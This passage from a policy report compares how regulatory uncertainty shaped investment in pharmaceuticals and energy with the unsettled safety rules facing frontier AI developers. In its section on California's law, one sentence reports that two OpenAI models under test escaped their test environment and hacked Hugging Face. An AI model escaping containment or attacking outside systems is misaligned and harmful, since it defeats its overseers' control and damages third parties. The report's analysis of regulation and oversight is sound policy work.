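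American pressure explains the agreement better than it explains the original cancellations. The Trump administration wanted other rich countries to pay more for new medicines, which strengthened the companies' case for higher British prices. Lucas denied that American pricing policy had influenced Merck's decision. Merck also did not make drugs in Britain for export to the United States, so tariffs gave it little reason to leave. Still, its research went mainly to American sites, and an executive negotiating with both governments might not admit to giving in to either.

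Companies paused or withdrew nearly £2 billion of investment before the UK-US pharmaceutical agreement, according to a health minister's letter quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Manufacturers’ body reports £2bn boost to pharma investment in UK*. *Green shoots for UK pharma investment* (2026), by the industry body ABPI, reports a similar sum in new investment since September 2025. The government and the industry have an interest in presenting the agreement as a success, and some of the new money is only promised. The chairs of six parliamentary committees have asked the National Audit Office to investigate the agreement's effect on the NHS, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* (2026).

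### Moving research without escaping the regulator

Merck's withdrawal could put pressure on the British government, but wherever the company does its research, it still needs approval to sell a drug in Britain and has to persuade the NHS to pay for it. Merck kept 1,600 people in the country, many of them running trials, dealing with regulators or selling medicines. The jobs it put at risk were in early research, which can support sales in any country.

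Device makers that launched in Europe first also had to satisfy the FDA eventually or give up American sales. Even the technology that was to leave Merck's animal-health site in Britain because of trade rules was moving closer to the company's customers in the EU, as banks did after Brexit. If a safety rule applied to every model sold in a country, a frontier developer would likewise have to comply or give up sales there, although it could launch elsewhere first.

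## What has unsettled regulation done to energy investment?

A wind farm resembles a data centre more than a drug or a mortgage does. The owner of either spends most of the money before earning anything, cannot move the foundations and needs a grid connection. Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, puts the cost of the turbines alone at more than $100 million for an average-sized American wind farm in 2019. Development takes three to four years, including six to nine months of construction, and the wind farm then runs for about 30 years.

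Energy investment is an imperfect comparison for frontier AI development. Many energy projects depend on a subsidy or a mandate, so their owners mostly fear losing that support, while frontier developers mostly fear new rules that would cost them money.

### Mandates in states that had changed their minds

More than half of American states have passed a renewable portfolio standard, which requires power companies to get a set share of their electricity from sources such as wind and sunlight. A developer that builds a wind farm to meet this demand is betting that the mandate will last. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) uses an earlier reform to identify states where investors had reason to doubt that it would. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them. These eight had shown that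 they might abandon an energy policy after companies had invested in response to it. Their renewable mandates were no different from those of other states, so the mandates' requirements could not explain any difference in how developers responded.

*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011), an earlier presentation of the research, gives the average renewable capacity that developers added each year in the states that adopted a mandate.

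| Had the state repealed its electricity reform? | Before the mandate (MW a year) | After the mandate (MW a year) | Increase (MW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 28 | 204 | 176 |
| Yes | 45 | 108 | 63 |

The increase was 64% smaller in the states with a repeal. Wind power was spreading across the country, so some of the growth in both groups would have happened without any mandate. Fabrizio therefore controlled for national trends, electricity prices and the renewable capacity each state already had. She told The Daily Free Press, a student newspaper, that with these controls the mandates had no significant effect in the states with a repeal.

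Another of Fabrizio's results makes it unlikely that those states were simply bad places to build. She estimated how much more renewable power each state needed to meet its own mandate, and how much the surrounding region needed. Developers in states with a repeal responded only about an eighth as strongly to their own state's unmet demand as developers elsewhere did, but about as strongly to the region's. They seem to have been willing to build in these states but unwilling to rely on the states' own mandates.

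With only eight repeals, an unusual state or two could affect the results. The study also separates the effect of credibility from that of stringency better than it separates the effect of uncertainty from that of lower expected value. As in Rodrik's model, a policy that may not last is worth less on average and is less predictable. A government whose rule may not last can therefore get much less investment than a neighbour with an identical rule, even if developers do not mind risk.

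Holburn (2012) makes a similar argument about Texas and Ontario, Canada, which both set early targets for renewable power. By 2010 Texas had far surpassed its 2015 target, while Ontario had barely reached half of its 2010 target. Holburn attributes part of the gap to greater regulatory risk in Ontario. But a comparison of two places cannot show how large that part was, and Holburn accepts that economic, social and environmental differences may also have mattered.

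### Coal plants waiting for a court

Companies can put off complying with a pollution rule, though they cannot move a coal plant to another state to escape it. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which aimed to reduce sulphur dioxide from power plants in the eastern United States. Plants already needed a permit for each ton they emitted, and from 2010 those covered by the rule would need two per ton. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the area it covered, argued in court that the rule should not apply to them. In December 2008 the court exempted Minnesota but not Florida or Texas.

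*Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017) compared plants in these three states with plants in the other states covered by the rule. A plant could reduce its emissions by installing a scrubber, expensive to build but cheap to run, or by switching to coal with less sulphur, which costs more each year but requires little commitment. By 2009, plants in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have installed a scrubber. They seem to have bought cleaner coal instead, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. According to the published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), plants in the three states reduced their pollution by 13% less on average.

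Scrubbers take one to two years to install, so those ordered after the ruling would have started operating around 2010. That year, plants in Florida and Texas were more likely to install one than those in the other states. None of Minnesota's nine generating units without scrubbers got one in 2010 or 2011.

Waiting to install scrubbers cost plants money overall, because permit prices rose as soon as the EPA announced the rule. In the working paper, Dorsey estimated that plants in Florida and Texas spent an extra $333 million on permits they would not have needed if they had installed scrubbers earlier. Plants in Minnesota saved $81 million by not building scrubbers they turned out not to need. The net cost was $252 million, but the published version puts it at $124 million, so it is much clearer that waiting lost money than how much it lost.

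Some other explanations are unlikely. Companies that owned plants both in the three states and elsewhere reduced emissions less in the three states, so their managers' attitudes do not explain the difference. Plants in the three states had also responded normally to an earlier sulphur rule. But the lawsuit made the rule less likely to apply, as well as making the outcome uncertain. A company that simply expected to win would also have put off buying a scrubber until it lost, and cleaner coal would have suited it just as well as it suited a company keeping its options open.

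The delay was much greater among plants with no guarantee of recovering the cost of new equipment. In some parts of Texas, regulators let power companies recover this cost through customers' bills. Plants elsewhere in the state fell behind on emissions by about three times as much. Frontier developers are more like those plants in this respect, because they have no captive customers to pay for equipment they turn out not to need.

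### The tax credit that kept expiring

Since 1992, the United States has given wind farms a tax credit for the electricity they generate in their first ten years. For most of that time, a wind farm qualified only if it started operating before the credit's expiry date. Barradale's *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* describes how Congress renewed the credit five times between 1999 and 2006, each time for only a year or two and usually after it had lapsed. The renewals applied retroactively, so wind farms that opened during a lapse still received the credit. Even so, construction swung sharply, from roughly 1,700 MW of new wind power in 2001 to about 400 MW in 2002, then back to roughly 1,700 MW in 2003 and about 400 MW in 2004.

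Barradale attributes the bad years to a deadlock between developers and the power companies that bought their electricity. People in the industry took those years as evidence that wind farms could not survive without the credit. If a wind farm needs 5 cents for each unit of electricity to cover its costs, and the credit is worth 2 cents, it can sell at 3 cents with the credit but must charge 5 cents without it.

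| Will the wind farm get the credit? | Least the developer can accept | Most the power company will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 3 cents | 3 cents or more | Contract at 3 cents |
| Certainly not | 5 cents | 5 cents, if wind power is worth that much to it | Contract at 5 cents |
| Perhaps | 5 cents | 3 cents | No contract |

In the uncertain case, the developer needs 5 cents because its lenders assume that Congress will not renew the credit. The power company refuses to pay 5 cents because the developer would keep the extra 2 cents if Congress renewed the credit. They could sign a contract that sets one price with the credit and another without it. Barradale found that power companies avoided such contracts, partly because they did not want Congress to learn that they would buy wind power without the credit.

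The deadlock shows how uncertainty can do more harm than the worst possible outcome, but Barradale goes too far in calling the cycle unrelated to the economics of wind. In a 2006 survey of people who had attended wind energy conferences, respondents thought on average that only a third of projects would go ahead if the credit ended permanently. Construction would therefore have fallen steeply even if everyone had known the credit was gone. However, only 8% to 9% of those invited answered, and people who benefit from a subsidy may exaggerate how much they need it.

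Uncertainty also partly caused the good years, because developers hurried to finish projects before each expiry date. Chen estimates that in 2011 developers put the chance of renewal at about 30%. If they had been certain of renewal, they would have started 53% fewer projects that year and an average of 24% more in each year from 2012 to 2018. The total number of projects would have been about the same, but many would have opened later with better turbines, raising output by 8.7%.

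These figures come from a model of developers' decisions, which assumes they expected a lapsed credit never to return. Chen also used the model to estimate the effect of telling developers early whether the credit would continue, with the odds of renewal unchanged. Early notice produced only 14% of the benefit of guaranteeing renewal. The other 86% came from raising the expected value of the credit. If AI policy works similarly, a government that announces its decisions earlier would get only a small part of the benefit of promising AI developers favourable terms.

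Other work also finds that the threat of a subsidy cut can speed up investment. *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty*, a theoretical study of guaranteed electricity prices, finds that investors build sooner if a cut becomes more likely or would be larger. RTO Insider reports that American solar developers recently shifted from completing projects to starting new ones in time to qualify for tax credits. They started more projects while completions fell by nearly 40% in one quarter, so anyone counting only completions would have wrongly concluded that developers were withdrawing.

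### Reasons to build anyway

In 2005, the EU's Emission Trading Scheme began requiring power plants to have an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU set the rules for a few years at a time, while a new power plant would run for decades. In *Regulatory Uncertainty*, Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009) found that German power companies did not necessarily postpone investment, and identified three motives for going ahead.

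Companies had three motives for investing while carbon rules were unclear. The first was to secure resources that competitors might otherwise take, which for a power company could include a good site or a place in a manufacturer's order book. The second was to use resources they already had, such as spare land at an existing site and a grid connection that a new plant could share. The third was to relieve pressure from institutions such as governments, which may want new plants whether or not the rules are clear.

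Power companies also had less reason to postpone a plant until the EU had settled the rules for one trading period, because the rules for the next would still have been undecided. Steelmakers and other exporters threatened to move abroad, but moving would not have helped power companies much because their plants have to be connected to the customers they serve.

Hoffmann and colleagues based these conclusions on a case study covering 80% of German power generation. The study still relied on a small set of interviews, because a handful of companies owned most of the country's power plants. Interviews can reveal motives that statistics miss, but managers may give a strategic reason for a decision they made on other grounds. Interviews also cannot show how much more the companies would have built under settled rules. The finding is best read as a counterexample to the idea that uncertainty always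 causes delay.

In a second counterexample, Brooke Wang found that American polluters installed more equipment to reduce pollution when climate policy was more uncertain, the opposite of what Dorsey found. The two findings may be compatible, because the uncertainty in Dorsey's case came from a lawsuit that could only relax the rule, while the companies Wang studied had reason to expect stricter treatment. At uncertain times, they were also more likely to face penalties from the EPA, and large investors were selling shares in them. Reducing pollution early would have protected them from stricter treatment.

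Most of the other evidence on climate policy suggests that uncertainty reduces investment. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, found that it reduces investment and research most at the companies with the greatest exposure to climate change. Wang, Wurgler and Zhang (2023), in *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment*, studied Chinese cities where subsidies depended on air pollution, which varied with the weather. Companies did less environmental research where the weather made subsidies harder to predict. This study comes closer than most to isolating the effect of uncertainty, because the weather does not depend on the government's attitude towards an industry.

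### Spain's cuts to existing solar plants

In 2007 Spain guaranteed new solar plants a price far above the market rate for 25 years. Companies rushed to finish plants before a deadline in September 2008, after which new plants would get a lower price, and Spain added more solar power that year than any other country. The guarantee was very costly for the electricity system, and in late 2010 the government limited how many hours a year existing plants could receive the guaranteed price. In 2013 it replaced the guarantee with a return it considered reasonable, about 7.4% a year before tax.

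People usually call these cuts retroactive. Lawyers sometimes distinguish a retroactive law, which changes what has already happened, from a retrospective one, which changes only future payments on investments made under the old terms. Spain let owners keep the money they had already received, but it counted past earnings when it calculated their future payments. Either way, an owner who had borrowed against 25 years of guaranteed payments could no longer rely on them.

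The solar plants stayed in place because their owners had already paid for the panels and earned more by running them than by removing them. Foreign investors filed dozens of arbitration claims over the cuts, and tribunals awarded many of them compensation, which Spain resisted paying. New construction almost stopped for several years, but lost trust cannot account for the whole collapse, because the government had also ended support for new plants in 2012. From 2019, Spain was again one of Europe's largest builders of solar power, after panels had become cheap enough to compete without the old subsidies. Investors could now make money without the government's promises about prices, so they evidently did not need to trust those promises.

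The Spanish case shows that exemptions for existing projects can fail. Developers rushed to build in 2008 because the government had promised that early plants would keep their terms. The rush made that promise so expensive to keep that the government broke it.

### Stop-work orders on offshore wind

The Trump administration has gone further and tried to stop wind farms already under construction. In August 2025 it halted work on Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, citing national security. Ørsted, the Danish company that owned half the project, had already installed 45 of the 65 turbines, according to IEEFA, a research group that studies energy finance. A federal judge blocked the order a month later, calling it "the height of arbitrary and capricious actions", as Spencer Fane's *The Federal Wind Energy Dance* reports.

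In December 2025 the administration paused Revolution Wind and four other offshore wind projects. The Department of the Interior's *The Trump Administration Protects U.S. National Security by Pausing Offshore Wind Leases* (2025) cited risks described in classified reports. By February 2, 2026, courts had blocked all five suspensions. According to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026), the government had not told the judges what new danger justified reversing years of approvals. The government had also let finished turbines keep running, although its stated concern was their operation rather than their construction. It lost a separate case over its pause on new wind approvals and dropped its appeal in June 2026 (Farah and Clark, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*, 2026).

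These victories did not end the uncertainty. In October the Trump administration acted against Revolution Wind again by seeking to rescind its approval, as Moritz (2026) reported in *Trump administration seeks to rescind approval for Revolution Wind*. According to WindAction's *Trump Administration asks court to let it re-evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*, this was the third attempt against the project. Ørsted had finished construction by then, and Canary Media's *A third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational* reports that the wind farm has since reached full capacity.

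Developers still lost a lot of money. Equinor, the Norwegian company building Empire Wind off New York, wrote down $955 million in the second quarter of 2025, mainly on that project and its port. It blamed tariffs and regulatory changes that made later projects in the area unlikely. Ørsted couldn't sell a share of another American wind farm on acceptable terms, so it raised about $9 billion from its shareholders. A smaller company without such shareholders might have had to abandon construction, whatever the courts decided.

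Most companies that had not started building abandoned their projects. The government paid them to surrender their leases, and by July 2026 it had ended nine planned wind farms at a cost of $2.7 billion (Patteson 2026, *Trump administration spending nearly $3 billion to kill offshore wind projects*). A further $1.2 billion settlement in August brought the total to nearly $4 billion (McDermott 2026, *Trump administration's latest buyback of offshore wind leases*). A lease is an inexpensive way to keep the option of building later, perhaps under a friendlier president. Because the companies gave up theirs, a change of policy in 2029 would not revive the projects without new leases.

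### Where the money went

Little of the money from the surrendered leases is known to have left the United States. World Oil's *DOI settlement redirects $765 million from offshore wind to gas, geothermal projects* (2026) describes how Invenergy gave up four leases and agreed to invest $765 million in other kinds of energy. Such agreements do not show where companies would have invested without them, and a gas project that a company was already planning can count towards its promise. Roll Call's *New critique of offshore wind clawbacks* (2026) reports criticism that the buyouts had not yet shown a return from the promised investments. Eight states have challenged the buyouts, according to Canary Media's *Trump’s $4B in offshore wind buyouts spur legal blowback from states*.

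The best evidence of a move abroad is Ørsted's announcement in October 2025 that it would concentrate on offshore wind in Europe. But it also planned to cut about a quarter of its jobs, so it was shrinking as well as shifting its focus. The American orders were both hostile and unpredictable, and a developer certain that the government would oppose every new project would have had even more reason to look elsewhere.

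In a German survey, far more companies had postponed investment because of energy policy than planned to invest more abroad. Clean Energy Wire's *Energy policy uncertainty delays some companies’ investments in Germany* (2017) reports that 9.1% had postponed investment for that reason, while 2.2% planned to invest more abroad. Among companies with annual revenue above €50 million, 36.2% had postponed investment. The companies surveyed used energy rather than producing it, so many could move more easily than a power company can. Their answers may reflect high energy costs as well as uncertainty.

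How much a company had already spent seems to have mattered more than how uncertain the rules were. Ørsted had installed most of its turbines and went to court to finish the rest, while companies that held only leases accepted money from the government. Owners of coal plants put off installing scrubbers when a ruling was due, and wind developers hurried to begin construction when an early start would secure ten years of tax credits. An AI developer with a half-built data centre would probably fight to complete it, whereas one that had only bought land and a place in the queue for electricity could sell both and build elsewhere.

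## How unsettled are the safety rules for frontier AI?

The safety rules that bind frontier developers in December 2026 are fairly light and resemble what the largest companies were already doing. The rules that may replace them are much harder to predict, especially in the United States, where most of these companies are based. California's government wants the power to shut down dangerous models, Congress has several competing proposals before it, and the Trump administration has restricted models without waiting for any of them.

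### Laws that follow company practice

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, but three states have. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. As CSIS explains, these laws require a developer to publish a framework for managing severe risks, assess its models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report most incidents, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

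For a company that already published such a framework, the added cost is probably small. New York's legislators removed a ban on releasing high-risk models before their bill became law, and California's removed a requirement to hire outside evaluators before theirs did. Illinois kept such a requirement. CSIS says the laws resemble company practice because the same few companies, researchers and campaign groups helped to shape both. Existing practice is also a low standard. In a rating by the organisation SaferAI, which CSIS cites, the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management.

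Even modest laws leave some doubt about whom they cover. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above that compute threshold by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. These estimates depend on what developers disclose, so outsiders can't easily tell which companies the laws cover.

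It is also unclear how strictly California will enforce SB 53. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI violated the law. A law based on companies' own frameworks can be easy to comply with on paper and still expose a company to penalties if it breaks its own promises.

### California reconsiders the shutdown switch

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. The next month OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

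Governor Gavin Newsom then set up a group of experts to recommend changes. His September order asked them to consider a shutoff and independent audits but did not require either, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The recommendations came out on November 18. Under them, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

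These proposals reverse the trend that CSIS found five months earlier. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a shutdown requirement, but none of the later state bills that CSIS compared did. Based on the laws passed up to June, a developer would have expected California's next one to add more disclosure rules. It now has to plan for outside testing and perhaps a shutdown order, so the expected cost is higher and the range of possible costs is wider.

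The content of any new law is still open. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to act quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But even supporters describe the plan differently. The governor's office wants the power to cap recursive self-improvement, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the plan for including a ban on it. The law's effect would also depend on how it defines recursive self-improvement. A rule limited to models that work "without human input" might forbid almost nothing that developers do today, but one that covered all automated AI research could slow their ordinary work.

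Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how far California's law should go. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models*, describes an October letter in which Anthropic proposed letting the state's attorney general ask a court to stop a company from releasing a model, using it internally or developing it further. Anthropic also wanted auditors inside the leading companies, paid from a state-run fund. OpenAI supported in-house auditors and shutdown controls but not court orders to block models. The companies' support makes a stronger law more likely, but it doesn't settle whether courts could block models, the provision that could cost them most.

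### Will federal law override the states?

Congress can also override a state law, which is called preemption. Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed several versions of preemption.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|
| Moratorium in a budget bill, 2025 | Would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, but Congress dropped it |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Would block state laws on AI development for three years |
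| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would bar new state duties on developers in three areas |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws, but the text is unpublished |
| Proposed revision of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Would let stricter state laws stand |

The June draft was so broad that Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall because of its effect on state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then introduced its frontier-model provisions separately (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Their bill would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan called for a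 federal minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Such a minimum would leave California free to adopt most of its plan, but someone would still have to decide whether each state law was stricter than the federal one.

The Senate proposal could be stricter on developers while weakening the states. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

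None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. It will lapse with the current Congress in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that they won 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races undecided at the time. They will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes.

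The administration has tried to weaken state laws on its own. The December 2025 order that created the Justice Department's task force also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, proposed a statement that federal rules could override a state law such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this.

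States have sometimes backed down before a court could decide. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued, Broadband Breakfast reports. That law mainly addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic harm, but a frontier-safety bill in Utah also failed, in the state Senate, after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Even so, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president's warning. A developer therefore cannot assume that a state law will survive, or that federal opposition will remove it.

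### Voluntary tests and sudden orders

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invites, but does not require, developers to let the government examine their models before release. His administration had considered a stronger order after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying an order under which future models would be "proven safe" before release. CSIS reports that the government's testing centre also has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

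Ten days after the voluntary order of June 2, the government used export-control powers to block non-citizens' access to two Anthropic models. Developers had little reason to expect this from the order, which created no licence to apply for and no standard to meet in advance. Reading the AI bills in Congress would not have prepared them either.

The testing arrangement may not last either. The government has renamed the centre twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in the centre's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence. A voluntary arrangement can also create legal risks for the companies that join it. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, which must be consistent with their legal obligations and with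 what they tell Congress and regulators.

Officials with discretion can also treat rival companies differently. Kahn describes Trump criticising Anthropic in September while resisting calls, some from the heads of AI companies, to slow development. If officials favour one company and distrust another, the two face different levels of uncertainty under the same laws. This is an example of the firm-level political risk that Hassan and colleagues measured.

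Some of the bills would restrain this kind of action. The FRONTIER Act would let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but if the developer objected, the government would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The procedure would therefore be more predictable for developers, though breaking an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

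Anthropic's own draft bill would go further in protecting developers from sudden orders. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Critics objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override state laws.

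### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI systems that are far more capable than humans or have certain traits leading towards that capability, and it would pause advanced AI development.

The ban has little chance of becoming law before Trump leaves office in January 2029. If he vetoed it, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. By WilmerHale's count, they would need at least 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate, even if every Democrat supported the ban.

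An unlikely ban can still add a lot of uncertainty. If a ban would cost a developer $100 billion and has a 2% chance of passing, the expected cost is $2 billion, but the standard deviation is $14 billion. Nobody can estimate these odds with much confidence, and the developer may care more about a narrower measure that could pass sooner. Casar has said that a ban on recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would resemble part of California's plan.

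### What Europe delayed and what it did not

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer covered must document its models and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering. The Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's AI Office can also add smaller models to this group. CSIS concludes that EU law covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

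The Act describes these duties only in broad terms, so the Commission had experts draw up a code of practice to explain how companies could meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code calls for outside evaluation, but a developer may skip it if a model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that the code's safety measures largely match companies' own frameworks. The expected cost may therefore be modest for a company that has signed, though higher than in California.

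In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. After four months, it is too early to tell how the Commission will use these powers, or how it will treat a company such as Meta that must show compliance by other means. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this later deadline matters less each month as developers replace those models.

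The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but not its duties for frontier models.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
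| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products that already have safety rules | August 2027 | August 2028 |

A frontier developer gains extra time only if it also sells one of these high-risk systems. The omnibus may still affect its expectations, because a legislature that postpones one set of deadlines shortly before they arrive could postpone others, as the EU repeatedly did with its medical device law. The companies that had prepared for the original dates gained the least from the delay.

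### A missing British bill and a Chinese plan

Britain has no law specifically on the safety of frontier models. In July 2024 its new Labour government said it would seek to place binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful ones, but Parliament has not passed a bill. The government's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement and cannot block a release. Britain's current rules are therefore lighter than the EU's, but developers have no text from which to estimate the cost of a future law, so in Marcus and colleagues' terms they face ambiguity rather than risk.

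China already regulates AI services offered to the public. Since 2023, companies have had to register many of these services and assess their security before launch, and since 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Many of the requirements concern the content a service may generate, including political content, so they are only partly safety rules in the sense used here. The 2023 measures exempt systems that companies develop but do not offer to the public.

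A general AI law appeared in the Chinese government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but never passed. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could extend to training, which the 2023 measures largely do not cover. The announcement makes stricter rules more likely, but developers cannot yet tell what those rules will require. Chinese regulators also have wide discretion in enforcing existing rules, so a new law may reduce uncertainty less than it would elsewhere.

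### Congress or the president?

In the United States, legislation could produce a wider range of outcomes than executive action, from a federal law that overrides most state rules to a ban on the most advanced systems. But legislation gives more warning, because a bill's text is published before it passes and usually sets a date for taking effect, while an executive order or directive can take effect the day it is issued. This president's veto also makes the most extreme bills unlikely to become law for two years.

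For a developer about to release a model, executive discretion is probably a larger source of uncertainty than legislation. The company could challenge an order in court, as the owners of offshore wind farms did successfully, but the model would lose much of its value during the case. The evidence that executive discretion matters more is thin, because it comes mostly from one directive and from pressure on a few states. Legislation matters more for a company choosing where to put a data centre that will run for decades, since several presidents will hold office in that time.

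By Bernanke's reasoning, executive discretion is also a weaker reason to wait than a possible California bill. California may publish the bill within weeks, so a developer could reasonably postpone a decision that depends on it. The developer has no set date for learning how the administration intends to use its powers, and a new president in 2029 could use them differently.

A new law might not reduce officials' discretion. California's plan and the Senate draft would both give officials a new power to stop a model. Passing either would settle whether there will be a rule, but developers would then have to guess when officials would use that power.

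| Jurisdiction | Rules in force | What is unsettled | When it may be settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No frontier safety law; voluntary testing | Whether Congress acts and overrides the states; how the president uses existing powers | Congress: from January 2027. President: perhaps not before 2029 |
| California | SB 53 | Content of a stronger law; enforcement; federal override | New bill promised for early 2027 |
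| New York and Illinois | RAISE Act from January 2027; SB 315 adopted in 2026 | Enforcement; federal override | Depends partly on Congress |
| European Union | AI Act duties, enforceable since August 2026 | How strictly the Commission enforces them; later amendments | As the first cases are decided |
| United Kingdom | No frontier safety law; voluntary testing | Whether a bill comes and what it says | No date |
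| China | Registration, security assessments and labelling for public services | Content of planned laws and standards; enforcement | No date |

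## Have frontier AI developers moved, and could they?

No frontier developer has announced that it is moving its headquarters abroad because of AI rules. In 2026 Anthropic had more reason to consider moving than any developer before it. The US government shut it out of military contracts and later cut off access to its best models without notice, while officials in Britain and Austria tried to attract it. These events are the closest thing so far to a test of whether unpredictable government drives developers abroad, although they mostly concern one company over nine months.

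### The Pentagon dispute and the London office

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, but refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After months of negotiation failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at the end of February that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the formal letter arrived on March 4.

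It was unclear how much business the company would lose. Amodei argued that the designation applied only where a customer used Claude directly in a contract with the department. Hegseth had also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, and Trump had banned the company's products throughout the government. In August a federal judge in San Francisco blocked both orders and struck down one version of the designation. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld that version by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says the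 designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

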